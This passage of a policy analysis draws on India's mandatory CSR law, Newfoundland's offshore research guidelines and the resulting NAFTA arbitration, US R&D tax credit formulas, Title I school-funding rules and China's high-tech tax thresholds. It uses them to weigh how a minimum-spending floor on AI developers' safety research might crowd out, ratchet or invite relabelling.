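Rajgopal and Tantri (2023), in *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility*, used a longer record and a group of exempt companies. They found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the mandate cut back once it covered them. Tantri (2023), in *How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy*, gives the main numbers for the five years before the law and the five years after. Average spending rose from 0.7 to 2.2 percent of profit among companies that had spent less than 2 percent, and fell from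 10.8 to 3.6 percent among those that had spent more.

The law did not cause all of the two-thirds fall in spending, since companies that had spent more than 2 percent but were too small for the law to cover also cut back sharply. Covered companies each cut 7.87 million rupees more than these exempt companies did, or about 30 percent of what they had been spending, which is a better estimate of the law's effect. Mean reversion probably explains much of the rest, because when a company gives away a tenth of its profit, it is often only because its profit collapsed that year. The 30 percent estimate would be too low, though, if the law also led exempt companies to see 2 percent as the normal amount and cut their spending.

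Other summaries of this research give different figures. Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal teaches, reported a 67 percent decline from an early working paper. That equals the fall from 10.8 to 3.6 percent, so it probably leaves out the comparison with exempt companies. Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated* (2022) gives 33 percent, which matches a figure in Tantri's summary for the fall in spending relative to a company's assets. A more serious disagreement is over total social spending, which the law reduced according to the 2022 brief but increased by 82 percent according to Tantri. An increase is much more plausible, since Dharmapala and Khanna also found one, and Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Social Responsibility is not a Zero-Sum Game* puts the national total at $1.43 billion in 2014 and $2.67 billion in 2019.

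Neither of those increases measures how much spending the law added. Profits grew over the period, so the required 2 percent grew too. Many companies had also donated before the law without publishing the amounts, so part of the increase is giving that already existed but had not been reported.

### Why the leaders cut back

Rajgopal and Tantri's explanation is that a gift loses its value as a signal once the law requires it. Dharmapala and Khanna had earlier suggested the same thing, using an example with two kinds of company. Before the law, good companies spend 4 percent and bad ones nothing, so customers can tell them apart. The law then makes the bad ones spend 2 percent. The good ones might have to spend 8 percent to stand out as clearly as before, and if that costs more than the reputation is worth, they will settle for 2 percent too. One Indian executive told the press that giving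 had once been a big reputation builder and that "now it's just about legal compliance".

The former high spenders' advertising supports this account. They increased it by about 25 percent, and the increase cost roughly as much as they had saved on social causes. If they had been giving purely out of generosity, they would have had no reason to buy publicity instead. Dharmapala and Khanna, however, found that covered companies in general became less likely to advertise after the law. The two results are compatible because most covered companies were new to social spending. These companies had to pay for good works anyway and could save on advertising, while the former high spenders were losing the publicity that their good works used to bring.

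Rajgopal and Tantri also found that the former high spenders became less profitable: their return on assets fell by about 8 percent of its earlier level. They take this as evidence that voluntary giving had been worth more to these companies than the advertising that replaced it. They may be right, but 8 percent is a lot to attribute to a change in publicity, and the high spenders may have differed from the exempt companies in other ways that affected their profits.

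Signalling also doesn't fully explain what happened. The law made companies publish what they spent, so anyone who cared could still tell a company spending 4 percent from one spending 2. The top spenders cut back anyway, which counts against the hope that High would benefit from publishing a 12 when others publish an 8. However, hardly any customers read a soap maker's CSR report before buying soap. The people whose opinion matters most to an AI developer, such as safety researchers choosing an employer, are far more likely to know how much each developer spends.

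Other explanations for the cut don't involve signalling. The 2 percent may have become a *focal point*, a number people settle on because everybody knows it. Dharmapala and Khanna compare it with a 1993 US tax rule that stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of an executive's salary. Some companies that had paid their chief executives less then raised the salaries to $1 million. Tantri adds more practical reasons: compliance made each project more expensive to run, boards had less flexibility in approving projects, and it was hard to divide a project into a part that counted towards the 2 percent and a part that exceeded it. Some of the cut may also reflect a loss of intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake.

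India's data are not enough to determine which explanation matters most, and each calls for a different precaution in a safety floor. If the leading firms cut back because spending no longer set them apart, the regulator should publish each developer's share prominently, perhaps with a separate grade for those well above the minimum. If they treated 2 percent as the target, a higher minimum, or a second official figure above it for developers to aim at, would help more than publicity. If the paperwork put them off, the regulator should audit only the required 8 units, not the other 4.

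### Companies that had spent little

The requirement worked better for companies that had been spending little, though not immediately. Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski (2021), in *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India*, followed 39,736 companies through the law's first two years. Covered companies became more likely to report social spending, but they spent only 1 percent of profit on average, half the required amount.

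Bansal and colleagues also found that a company tends to spend more on social causes when similar companies do, and that this effect became weaker after the law. They attribute the change to outside pressure displacing companies' own motives. A simpler possibility is that companies used to watch each other to learn what was normal, and the law then gave them a standard. Either way, the earlier arithmetic for Low, Middle and High leaves out this loss of peer influence. If Middle spends 5 units partly because High spends 12, a floor can weaken High's influence over Middle even if High never cuts its own spending.

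*Choosing Beyond Compliance Over Dormancy* (Jain, Desai and colleagues, 2023) challenges the ceiling effect most directly. Jain and colleagues studied 238 large private-sector companies between 2015 and 2019. The share spending more than 2 percent rose from 13 to 33 percent, and total spending rose by over 56 percent. They conclude that committed companies mostly embraced the law and went beyond it.

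The study's data start in the law's first year, however, so a company that dropped from 5 to 2 percent in 2015 and rose to 2.1 percent by 2019 would count as having gone beyond the law. Many companies just above 2 percent may only have been leaving a safety margin, or making up for an earlier shortfall, as some had promised to do. The study shows that 2 percent did not stay a rigid ceiling in later years, but it can't show whether companies that spent more than that before the law ever returned to their old levels.

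Jain and colleagues tried to collect spending figures from before the law but gave up. Of the top 100 companies not owned by the government, only three had published full details. The large Reliance and Tata groups had described their social projects at length without saying what they cost. Dharmapala and Khanna treated such gaps as zeros in their analysis of nearly 4,000 companies. Jain and colleagues are right that this is unsafe, because a company that had already been giving without reporting the amount would look like a new donor. The objection applies less to the sample of 55 companies, all of which reported figures for both years. But it would apply fully to AI developers, which also describe their safety work at length and rarely publish its cost. A regulator who later wants to measure what a spending floor has added needs to collect those figures before anyone expects the floor.

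Chhaochharia, Sen and Xu (2022), in *Regulation-induced CSR*, compared similar districts that received different amounts of the required spending. Each million rupees for education was associated with 138 additional student-years of school enrolment, and schools gained teachers and facilities. These gains are evidence that a good part of the required spending was real.

Some companies complied more seriously than others. *Beyond disclosure* compares Indian companies' social and environmental ratings with those of similar companies abroad. Of the Indian companies that had spent less than 2 percent, 87 percent raised their spending and 29 percent reached 2 percent. Ratings improved at companies that raised their spending substantially and had a mostly independent committee with some expertise. They improved much less where the money went to political causes or family trusts, which are hard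 for outsiders to inspect. Companies chose how seriously to comply, so the committees may not have caused the improvement. The pattern still suggests a risk that Low could meet a safety floor with a programme that nobody competent supervises.

### Penalties, unspent money and carry-forward

India later made the rule much stricter, as Vikramaditya Khanna (2025) describes in *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*. Amendments in 2019 removed the option of explaining a shortfall and threatened companies and their officers with criminal liability. After businesses protested, the government replaced the criminal penalties in 2021 with fines of up to 10 million rupees for a company and 200,000 for an officer.

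A company also can no longer keep what it fails to spend. It has to put the money in a separate account, and anything still unspent after three years goes to an approved fund such as the Prime Minister's relief fund. This probably matters more than the fines. Under the old rule, a company that found no worthy cause saved 2 percent of its profit. Now it loses the money either way, so it has little reason not to look for one. Khanna, who sees the changes as a step towards an ordinary tax, reports that most companies now comply and that spending has grown a great deal since the early studies, even though courts have imposed very few penalties.

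A safety floor could have a similar provision, under which a developer that fell 3 units short would owe 3 units of compute to outside researchers. The AI Futures Project would let developers meet their minimum by donating compute, and this provision would require a donation from those that fell short of the minimum. Unlike money, unused chip time cannot be saved, so the developer would have to pay in cash or provide compute from the next year's capacity.

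Since January 2021, a company that spends more than the law requires in one year has also been able to subtract the excess from its requirement in any of the next three years. The rule is fair to companies whose projects cost much more in some years than in others. Without it, a company that built a hospital wing one year would still have to spend the full 2 percent the next.

Carry-forward lets a company that regularly spends more than the required minimum legally skip a year of spending. Suppose High has to spend 8 units a year and spends 12. After three years it has 12 units of credit, and in the fourth year it can use 8 of them and spend nothing. Its total over the four years is 36 units, against a requirement of 32. The annual minimum therefore works as a minimum on the four-year average, with the voluntary excess from earlier years counting toward the fourth year's requirement.

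How much harm carry-forward does depends on what High would do without it. If High would have cut its spending to 8 immediately, carry-forward gives it a reason to wait, because the extra 4 units it spends now save it 4 units later. If High would have stayed at 12 for good, the credits expire unused, but until they do, a finance director looking for savings in a bad year can point out that the company has already met next year's requirement. None of the studies of India's high spenders covers the years after 2021, so there is no evidence yet on how they use their credits.

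Timing would matter more for AI developers than it does for charities. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because it protects for longer, and carry-forward encourages developers to do it early. But some research has to wait until the newest models exist. A developer would be most tempted to use its credits when the race with its rivals was closest and it wanted every chip for training, which could well be the year when safety research on its latest model mattered most. A regulator could limit credits to a small part of any year's requirement, say a quarter. High would then still have to spend 6 units in its fourth year.

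The regulator would also have to decide whether to measure credits in units of compute or in percentage points. Suppose High's compute doubles every year and it earns 4 units of credit, equal to 4 percent of its compute that year. Three years later, 4 units would be half a percent of its compute, so credits measured in units would lose most of their value before they expired. If credits were measured in percentage points, High could use 4 units of old research to avoid doing 32 units of new research.

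### From Indian companies to AI developers

The Indian figures allow a rough estimate of how a partial ceiling effect would change the contributions of Low, Middle and High. Suppose that High gives up two thirds of its excess, as the ten large companies did, and that Low and Middle close 54 percent of their shortfall, as the other 45 did. With a floor of 8, Low and Middle add 4.9 units and High cuts 2.7, so the total rises by about 2 units instead of 9. With a floor of 5, Low adds 1.6 units and High cuts 4.7, so the total falls by about 3. Even if strict enforcement made Low comply fully with the floor of 5, the total would still fall by 1.7.

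These are illustrations, not forecasts, but the two situations are alike in some important ways. In both, companies started from very different levels, a few of them did much of the spending, and the leaders cared about their reputation. The law also sets one number for every company, which a board can easily adopt as its target.

The biggest difference is that safety research often improves an AI developer's product, while paying for a school doesn't improve a soap maker's soap. The ceiling effect should therefore be smaller for AI developers, at least for research that customers want.

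That advantage shrinks if the law copies India's exclusion of spending in the normal course of business. Lawmakers would have good reason to copy it, because otherwise Low could fill its quota with routine testing it needs to do anyway. But with the exclusion, only research with little commercial value would count. High would be doing that research out of conviction or for its reputation, the same reasons the leading Indian firms had given more than 2 percent. So the exclusion would make the floor add more research at Low, but it could also make High more likely to cut back.

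However, High would find it harder to make a cut quietly. An AI developer that cuts its safety research takes chips away from its own researchers, who know exactly what they have lost and can leave. An Indian company that stopped paying for a clinic mostly hurt patients, who had no say in how the company was run.

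## Counting only extra research in Newfoundland and the US tax code

India's law counted old donations as well as new ones. A stricter law would credit a developer only for research it would not have done anyway, so somebody would have to work out what the developer would have done without the law. Arbitrators in a Canadian oil dispute tried to do this project by project, and the US Congress has tried to do it with formulas based on each company's past spending.

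### The formula for offshore oil

The Canada-Newfoundland and Labrador Offshore Petroleum Board regulates the oil fields off Canada's east coast. The owners of two of them, Hibernia and Terra Nova, had promised to support research in the province, but their agreements did not give an amount. In November 2004 the Board adopted guidelines that did. For a producing field, the rule was roughly

required spending = the field's revenue × the industry's average ratio of research spending to revenue.

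The ratio came from several years of national statistics on oil and gas companies. If the average company spent 0.5 percent of its revenue on research, the owners of a field that earned 2 billion dollars had to spend 10 million dollars. Education and training also counted, but all of the spending had to take place in Newfoundland and Labrador. Owners who fell short could spend more later, pay the difference into a research fund run by the Board, or let the Board collect it from a bank guarantee.

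The Board did not ask whether the research was new, so a field's owners who already spent 10 million dollars on research in the province complied without changing anything. The question of which spending was extra came up only because two of the owners demanded their money back.

### Why the companies went to arbitration

Mobil and Murphy Oil, which owned parts of both fields, brought a claim in 2007 under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). According to Global Affairs Canada's *Mobil Investments Inc. and Murphy Oil Corporation v. Government of Canada*, they estimated their present and future losses at about 66 million Canadian dollars. They argued that the Board had imposed new spending on projects it had already approved, and that NAFTA forbids governments from making foreign investors buy local goods or services.

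In 2012 the tribunal rejected part of the claim because Canada had never clearly promised not to introduce such guidelines. But two of the three arbitrators found that the guidelines broke the ban on local purchasing requirements, so Canada had to compensate the companies for what the guidelines had cost them. This excluded research the companies would have paid for anyway, which the arbitrators had to separate from the rest.

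The arbitrators had very little evidence to work with. Their final decision, *Award* (2015), published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, describes how they ordered the companies to hand over documents that Canada had requested. The companies replied that they had none. Paul Phelan, a Mobil employee and one of the companies' main witnesses, had sorted the spending into ordinary and extra after the fact. The companies' lawyer argued that nobody could blame them for the missing paperwork, since the tribunal had not set the standard until 2012.

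Canada proposed some shortcuts. It wanted to treat research as ordinary if it met the needs of the oil fields, if the companies had thought of it before the guidelines, or if it was in line with their earlier promises. It also wanted to exclude every project that had started before 2009, because Phelan had said that neither field made any extra expenditures from 2004 to 2008. (The operators of the fields had spent those years fighting the guidelines in Canadian courts.)

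The arbitrators thought these tests were useful but not conclusive. A company required to spend money on research will look for research it can use, so a useful project can still be extra. Phelan admitted that the companies were looking for work of some benefit to the fields, "even if it is unnecessary".

### Sixteen items, one at a time

The arbitrators therefore went through 16 disputed items separately. For each one, the companies had to show with "reasonable certainty" that they would not have spent the money without the guidelines. They succeeded on at least 11 items and failed on at least three.

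| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Papers from industry workshops discussed the project as a way to comply with the guidelines | Extra |
| Competitors could use the results | Extra |
| The companies had moved an existing activity to Newfoundland, and claimed only the cost of moving it | Extra |
| Another company had funded a programme since 1998, and the claimants began to contribute only in 2009 | Extra |
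| Hibernia was replacing old safety equipment with the same standard type while the project developed a new one | Extra |
| The companies' own papers called a 2010 project "Phase II", and the first phase dated from 2007 | Not proved |
| The companies could not separate the study clearly from a broader one that they had to do anyway | Not proved |
| The study was vague, and the witness who described it worked mainly on the other field | Not proved |

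Several of the items concerned safety. Canada argued that safety research is necessary on an oil platform, so the companies would have paid for it anyway. The companies replied that ordinary spending on safety has a limit, just as not every car has all the newest safety features. The arbitrators agreed with the companies where a project went clearly beyond standard practice.

A developer that had to prove its safety research was extra would be in the same odd position as Mobil. Its lawyers would have to argue that the company could responsibly have sold its models without the research.

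The arbitrators even treated the companies' lack of vigour in pursuing one project as evidence in favour of the claim for it. That was reasonable, since companies often neglect work they do only because the regulator requires it. But a regulator who relied on such evidence would most easily credit the safety research that developers cared about least.

### What the missing baseline cost

The companies had not yet spent everything the guidelines required, and they wanted compensation for this shortfall too. The arbitrators gave them nothing for Terra Nova, where a large planned project would probably cover the shortfall. For Hibernia, they calculated the fraction of the companies' spending from 2009 to April 2012 that had been extra, and assumed the same fraction of the shortfall would be extra. They were willing to do this only for the near future.

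They also deducted 32 percent from the compensation for projects that qualified for Canadian research tax credits, because the government had already returned that share of what the guidelines required the companies to spend on them.

Canada had to pay 17.3 million dollars, made up of 12.6 million for extra spending and 4.7 million for the shortfall, plus further interest. The award doesn't measure how much research the guidelines added, because it covers only two of the fields' owners, leaves out what tax credits had paid for and already includes some interest. The two sides' legal costs, 8.2 million US dollars for the companies and 5.4 million Canadian dollars for Canada, were together nearly as large as the award.

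Mobil brought a second case over later years and eventually sought damages for the period up to 2047, when the fields were expected to close. The Government of Canada's *Canada's Counter-Memorial, Appendix A* (2016) again went through the new list item by item, down to a training course for engineers on Arctic projects. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Mobil Investments Inc. v. Government of Canada*, the parties settled in 2020.

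The arbitrators complained more than once that they had no clear baseline. They also pointed out that the companies could have avoided some of the uncertainty by paying the required amount into the Board's fund, because nobody would then have had to ask why a company chose a particular project. The AI Futures Project's suggestion that developers could donate compute to outside nonprofits has the same advantage, at least for developers not already donating.

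The burden of proof matters a lot when a company holds the records. If a regulator had to prove that Low would have done a project anyway, Low could win by keeping no records. The Newfoundland arbitrators put the burden on the companies, and refused to resolve doubts in their favour even though Canada had broken the treaty. This was probably right, but it means that some of the three rejected items may have been extra.

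AI developers would also be better prepared than Mobil, because they would know from the first day that a document linking a project to the legal requirement was worth money, and could attach one to every project. The workshop papers persuaded the arbitrators because nobody had written them for this purpose. Budgets would be reliable for the same reason if they dated from before anyone expected a law.

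### Four cents instead of 25

A formula can estimate extra research without investigating a company's motives. In 1981, Congress introduced a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's research spending above its average for the previous three years. A company that had averaged 100 million dollars a year and now spent 110 million could deduct 2.5 million from its taxes. The average served as an estimate of what the company would have spent anyway.

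But this year's spending is part of the average for the next three years. Suppose a company spends one extra dollar this year and then returns to its old plans, which have it spending more than its average every year. It gets 25 cents now. In each of the next three years its base is a third of a dollar higher, so its credit is 8.3 cents lower. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra dollar earns

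25 − 8.33 × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³) = 25 − 20.7 = 4.3 cents.

Without discounting, the company gains nothing, because the government has in effect lent it 25 cents without interest and collected the money in three instalments. Better performance now raises the standard for later, which gives people a reason to hold back. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*.

Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, calculated that the credit rate manufacturers actually faced stayed around 4 percent for most of the decade, when the official rate was 20 to 25 percent. Hall attributes the gap mainly to the rolling base. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending* cites an even lower estimate from confidential tax records, less than a tenth of the official rate between 1981 and 1984.

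Some companies lost money by spending more on research. A company spending less than its average got no credit for an extra dollar this year, but the dollar still raised its base for later years, which cost it up to 20.7 cents in credits. Companies that grew very fast could also lose money, because the law set the base at no less than half of current spending. Once that minimum applied, an extra dollar raised the current base by 50 cents and earned only 12.5 cents. If the company then grew more slowly, it lost 20.7 cents in later credits, for a net loss of about 8 cents.

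The formula also rewarded uneven spending. A company that spent 100 million dollars every year got no credit. If it alternated between 50 and 150 million, its base in each high-spending year was 83 million, and it got a credit of nearly 17 million every second year for the same average spending. Shifting real research between years is expensive, so few companies would do it just for the credit. An AI developer could do it more cheaply by concentrating its large safety experiments in alternate years.

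Hall nevertheless concludes that the credit worked. A 1 percent fall in the after-tax cost of research raised spending by about 1 percent in the short run, and the extra research was worth more than the lost taxes. Earlier studies had found much smaller effects. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that the credit added $200 million to $500 million a year from 1981 to 1985, or about 1 percent of private industrial research. Hall had data from later years, after companies had adjusted. The two results are closer than they seem, because a weak incentive can be good value if it costs the government little.

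Companies also could not count on the credit lasting. It was temporary from July 1981 until 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Tax Credit* (2016), and Hall notes that the repeated short extensions did not match how far ahead companies plan research.

### A fixed base, and then half a base

From 1990, Congress instead based the credit on a company's history in a fixed period. A company that had spent 5 percent of its sales on research in the mid-1980s got a base of 5 percent of its recent average sales. If those sales were $1 billion, the base was $50 million, and the credit was 20 percent of research spending above that. An extra dollar of research no longer raised the base in later years, so it could earn the full 20 cents.

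The new base became a worse estimate as companies changed. If this company's sales doubled and its research grew from 50 million to 80 million, the base rose to 100 million and the company got nothing, despite doing 60 percent more research. If its sales fell to 800 million and its research stayed at 50 million, it got a credit of 2 million. In a mid-1990s study published in Tax Notes, about 22 percent of the sampled companies could not claim the credit. Almost all of them were older companies whose sales had outgrown their research since the base period.

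This would be a serious problem with AI developers, whose revenue can multiply within a year or two. A base tied to revenue would quickly become too high to exceed, but nearly every developer would exceed a base fixed in dollars or units of compute just by growing.

Many companies now use a simplified credit instead, which the US Treasury describes as 14 percent of research spending above half of the company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents now but reduces the credit by 2.3 cents in each of the next three years, which leaves 8.2 cents at the same discount rate. That is almost twice as much as in 1981, although the official rate is lower. But a company that spends the same amount every year also gets a credit, because half of its normal spending counts as extra.

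| Rule | Yearly credit at a steady 100 | Reward for one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent above the three-year average | 0 | 4.3 percent |
| 20 percent above a fixed base of 100 | 0 | 20 percent |
| 14 percent above half the three-year average | 7 | 8.2 percent |
| 25 percent of all spending | 25 | 25 percent |

The fixed base looks best here only because the example assumes it matches what the company would have spent without the credit. If the company would have spent 130, the government subsidizes 30 units of research that would have happened anyway. If it would have spent 70, it must spend 30 more before earning any credit, so the credit may not influence it. The simplified credit wastes more money on ordinary research, but it is less affected by a wrong estimate.

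### ARI's tax credit pays for old research too

The 25 percent credit that ARI proposed in 2025 likewise requires a developer to spend more on eligible research than the year before. ARI's memo does not make clear whether the 25 percent would apply to the increase or to all eligible spending.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan, applies the credit to all of a developer's eligible research spending, as long as the total has gone up. In its worked example, a developer that spends $40 million gets a 25 percent credit, or $10 million. If the developer had spent $39 million the year before, a credit on the increase alone would have been $250,000.

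Haykel says the condition makes the credit reward new rather than existing research. That is true only of the first extra dollar, which qualifies the developer for the credit on the other 39 million. Each dollar after that earns 25 cents. A developer that didn't want to expand its safety work could raise its spending by 1 percent a year and still collect the credit.

The credit would be generous to High. If High went from 12 units to 12.1, it would get a credit worth about 3 units, but if it stayed at 12, it would get nothing. It could also alternate between 11 and 13 units and get a credit on 13 every second year without changing its average. Unlike an ordinary floor, the credit gives a leader a reason not to reduce its research gradually. But it does not penalise a developer for making one deep cut and then growing again from the lower level.

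The benefit may be less than 25 percent. A true credit would save the developer the full 10 million dollars, but Haykel describes the 10 million as income on which the developer would not have to pay tax. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 percent, that would save 2.1 million dollars, or about 5 percent of the 40 million.

### Supplement, not supplant

ARI calls its condition "maintenance of effort". In US school funding, the phrase usually means a weaker condition, that a school district may not cut its own spending much when it receives federal money. Since 1965 the federal government has given districts extra money for poor children under Title I. A district generally loses part of this grant if its state and local spending falls below 90 percent of the previous year's. The special education law allows no cut, with exceptions such as falling enrolment or the end of a large one-time purchase.

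Title I has a second rule, "supplement, not supplant", which requires districts to add the federal money to their own instead of using it as a replacement. For a long time, auditors enforced this item by item. They presumed that a district was replacing its own money if it used Title I to pay for something the law already required or something the district had paid for itself the year before. Canada made similar arguments in the Newfoundland case, but the auditors treated either fact as proof unless the district could show otherwise.

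The safest way to pass was to buy something visibly separate, such as an extra teaching assistant or a special class, even if the school needed better ordinary lessons. In 2015 Congress dropped the item-by-item test. Districts must now show that they distribute state and local money among schools without regard to which ones receive Title I money. An AI regulator who checked individual projects might similarly get separate safety teams with their own budgets, when changing how developers train their main models would have been more useful.

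The evidence on whether these rules prevent crowding out is discouraging. Nora Gordon, in *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004), studied districts whose grants changed sharply after new census figures on child poverty. More federal money raised total spending at first, but local governments offset much of it within about three years. Elizabeth Cascio, Gordon and Sarah Reber, in *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (2013), studied the start of Title I in the American South and found that each Title I dollar raised school spending by 46 cents in the average district. Neither study shows how much worse crowding out would have been without the rules, because there were no comparable districts outside them.

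A district can offset a grant without making a cut. If its budget would normally have grown by 5 percent, it can leave the budget unchanged, let the federal money cover the growth and still report that it maintained its effort. A ban on cuts therefore protects less of the added spending when budgets would normally grow faster. Suppose High has 100 units of compute this year and 200 the next, and a law bars it from cutting the 12 units it spends on safety research. High can stay at 12 units and let safety research fall from 12 percent of its compute to 6 percent.

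### Four ways to set a leader's minimum

Each of these rules can become a legal minimum for safety research. Low, Middle and High again start from 2, 5 and 12 units. High is considering a project that would raise it to 15 units for one year, and would then like to return to 12.

| Minimum | High, before the project | High, the year after | High, in the long run | Low, at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
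| Industry average | 6.3 | 7.3 | Depends on rivals | 6.3 |
| Own three-year average | 12 | 13 | 13.5 | 2 |
| Fixed historical base | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Ban on cuts | 12 | 15 | 15 | 2 |

Only the industry average asks anything of Low. It also leaves High free to cut its safety research almost in half. By definition, the shortfalls below an average add up to the same amount as the excesses above it, here 5.7 units. In the formula from the start, S and E are therefore equal, and the gain is

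(1 − r − c) × 5.7.

If High cuts two thirds of its excess, as the large Indian companies did, and the others fill a third of their shortfall by relabeling existing work, the law adds no safety research overall.

Hibernia and Terra Nova were too small to move the Canadian average much, but three AI developers would largely determine their own average. If High stayed at 12 and the others always met last year's average, the minimum would rise from 6.3 to 8.2, then to 9.5, and continue towards 12. If High dropped to 6.3 straight away, the minimum would stay at 6.3, and the industry would do no more safety research than before the law.

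A minimum based on High's own average protects the 12 units but discourages the new project. The ratchet is worse than in the tax credit, where the extra dollar drops out of the base after three years. Here High has to spend the higher minimum, and that spending goes into the next average. Three extra units in one year eventually raise the requirement by 1.5 units a year permanently. Under a complete ban on cuts, High would have to spend 3 extra units every year, even if the project lasted only one year.

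The 90 percent rule for schools is looser. After a year at 15, High could drop to 13.5, then 12.15, and be back at 12 in the third year. But the rule would also let High drop legally from 12 to 7.9 in four years. Exempting large one-time projects, as the special education rules do for some purchases, would help more, although it would give High a reason to classify as much of its research as possible as one-time projects.

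A fixed historical base avoids the ratchet if the base years end before developers hear about the rule. If the government announced that next year's spending would set the base, High could drop to 8 units that year and owe 4 units less every year afterwards. The base also has to be a share of compute, or growth will soon make it meaningless. A fixed base would be hard to defend politically, since it would hold High to 12 percent forever and Low to 2 percent.

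Combining a fixed base with a common floor would deal with part of that objection. If every developer had to spend at least 8 units and none could go below its own base, the three would spend 8, 8 and 12. The total of 28 is the same as under a floor of 8 alone when High does not cut its spending. High would still carry a heavier obligation than its rivals because it had voluntarily done more before the mandate. The government would also have to know that High's base was 12, and High would have a strong incentive to report a lower number, such as 9.

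## China's research thresholds and the relabelling of expenses

A developer whose minimum depends on its past spending gains by understating its safety research, while Low and Middle gain by overstating theirs under a common floor. Outsiders seldom see enough of a company's accounts to notice when it relabels other work as research. Chinese tax records are an exception, because they list research spending alongside the expenses that firms were most likely to relabel.

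China taxes most companies' profits at 25 percent, but a company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise under the InnoCom programme pays 15 percent. From 2008, a firm with sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million) had to spend at least 6 percent of its sales on research to qualify. The threshold was 4 percent for firms with sales of 50 to 200 million yuan and 3 percent for larger ones. Applicants also had to pass a special audit, employ enough graduates and researchers, and earn 60 percent of their revenue from high-tech products.

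The lower rate applies to the whole profit, so extra research earns no tax cut until the firm reaches the threshold, and then the firm gets all of it at once. Economists call such a jump a *notch*. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million, and qualifying saves it 3 million a year in tax. If it already spends 2.5 percent of sales on research, getting to 3 percent costs 1.5 million. If it spends 1.5 percent, getting there costs 4.5 million, which is more than the tax cut is worth. But if it covers half of that increase by relabelling other expenses as research, the cost falls to 2.25 million, which is less than the tax cut.

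### How a bunching estimate works

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Many firms reported research spending just at the threshold. Small firms bunched only at 6 percent, medium ones only at 4 and large ones only at 3. Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms had their own low tax rates and did not bunch at all. After losing those rates, they bunched at 3 percent too. The tax rule seems to be the only plausible cause of this pattern.

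Chen and colleagues used a *bunching estimate* to infer what the firms would have spent without the rule. They sorted firms into narrow bands by the share of sales they spent on research, and counted the firms in each band. They then fitted a smooth curve to these counts, leaving a gap around the threshold, where the rule could have changed what firms did. The curve's values in the gap estimate how many firms would have been in each band without the rule. They chose the edges of the gap so that the number of firms missing below the threshold matched the surplus at and just above it, because the rule can move firms between bands without changing the total number.

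The numbers in this example are invented, for large firms of equal size and a threshold of 3 percent.

| Research as a share of sales | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 3% | 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms observed | 200 | 140 | 95 | 55 | 200 | 75 |
| Firms on the smooth curve | 200 | 160 | 130 | 110 | 90 | 75 |
| Difference | 0 | −20 | −35 | −55 | +110 | 0 |

The 110 surplus firms at 3 percent match the 110 missing from the three bands below. Across the 490 firms between 1.5 and 3 percent, the average share is 2.32 percent, compared with 2.13 percent without the rule, so the rule raised reported research by about 9 percent. This estimate applies only to the group, because 90 of the 200 firms at 3 percent would have been there anyway and nobody can tell which ones they are.

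In the real data for 2011, reported research in the affected range was about 25 percent higher at large firms, 17 percent at medium firms and 10 percent at small ones. The estimate for medium firms is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points.

The same method could give badly wrong results for a safety floor, even if there were enough developers to draw a curve. Chen and colleagues could reasonably assume that firms at the threshold had come up from below, since the tax rule gave no firm a reason to do less research. In India, however, some companies raised their spending to the required 2 percent and others cut theirs to it. An evaluator who saw developers clustered at 8 percent and assumed they had all moved up would count High's cut as an increase. To avoid this, the evaluator would need each developer's earlier figures.

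### The missing administrative expenses

Chinese accounting rules put research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. A firm can therefore relabel a manager's salary as research without changing its total expenses. If many firms do this, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and Chen and colleagues found that they do. The drop was 0.8 percent of sales at large firms (about 26 percent of the research they needed to qualify), 1.3 percent at medium firms and 1.4 percent at small ones. Firms showed no drop at the thresholds for other size groups.

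Firms did not seem to cheat in other ways, such as understating their sales. Inventing expenses would have been difficult, because the tax authority keeps the invoices between firms and their business partners.

The drop could have an innocent explanation. Some firms may really have cut office spending to pay for research, or started to correctly record research they used to file under administration. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was innocent, and most of their results barely changed.

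They then built a model in which each firm decides whether to qualify, how much real research to do and how much to relabel, and adjusted it until the simulated firms resembled the real ones. In the fitted model, relabelling accounts for 24.2 percent of the research that qualifying firms report. The share ranges from about 4 percent for the firm at the 10th percentile to 42 percent for the firm at the 90th.

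Relabelled expenses are about a quarter of all reported research, so they make up much more than a quarter of the increase. If a large firm reports research of exactly 3 percent of sales and 24.2 percent of that is relabelled, its real research is 2.27 percent of sales. The median qualifying firm raised its real research by 16.4 percent, so this firm would have spent about 1.95 percent without the tax cut. Its reported research therefore rose by 1.05 percentage points, but its real research rose by only 0.32. Relabelling made up almost 70 percent of the increase. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median. But even if the firm had raised its real research by 29 percent, which only a tenth of qualifying firms exceeded, relabelling would still account for 59 percent of the increase.

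In the formula for the gain from a floor, r is the share of the *increase* that is relabelled, so the Chinese evidence suggests an r of about 0.7 rather than 0.24. With a floor of 8, Low and Middle report 9 more units, but only about 2.7 are real. If High also gave up two thirds of its excess, as the large Indian companies did, it would cut 2.7 units and the law would add no research overall.

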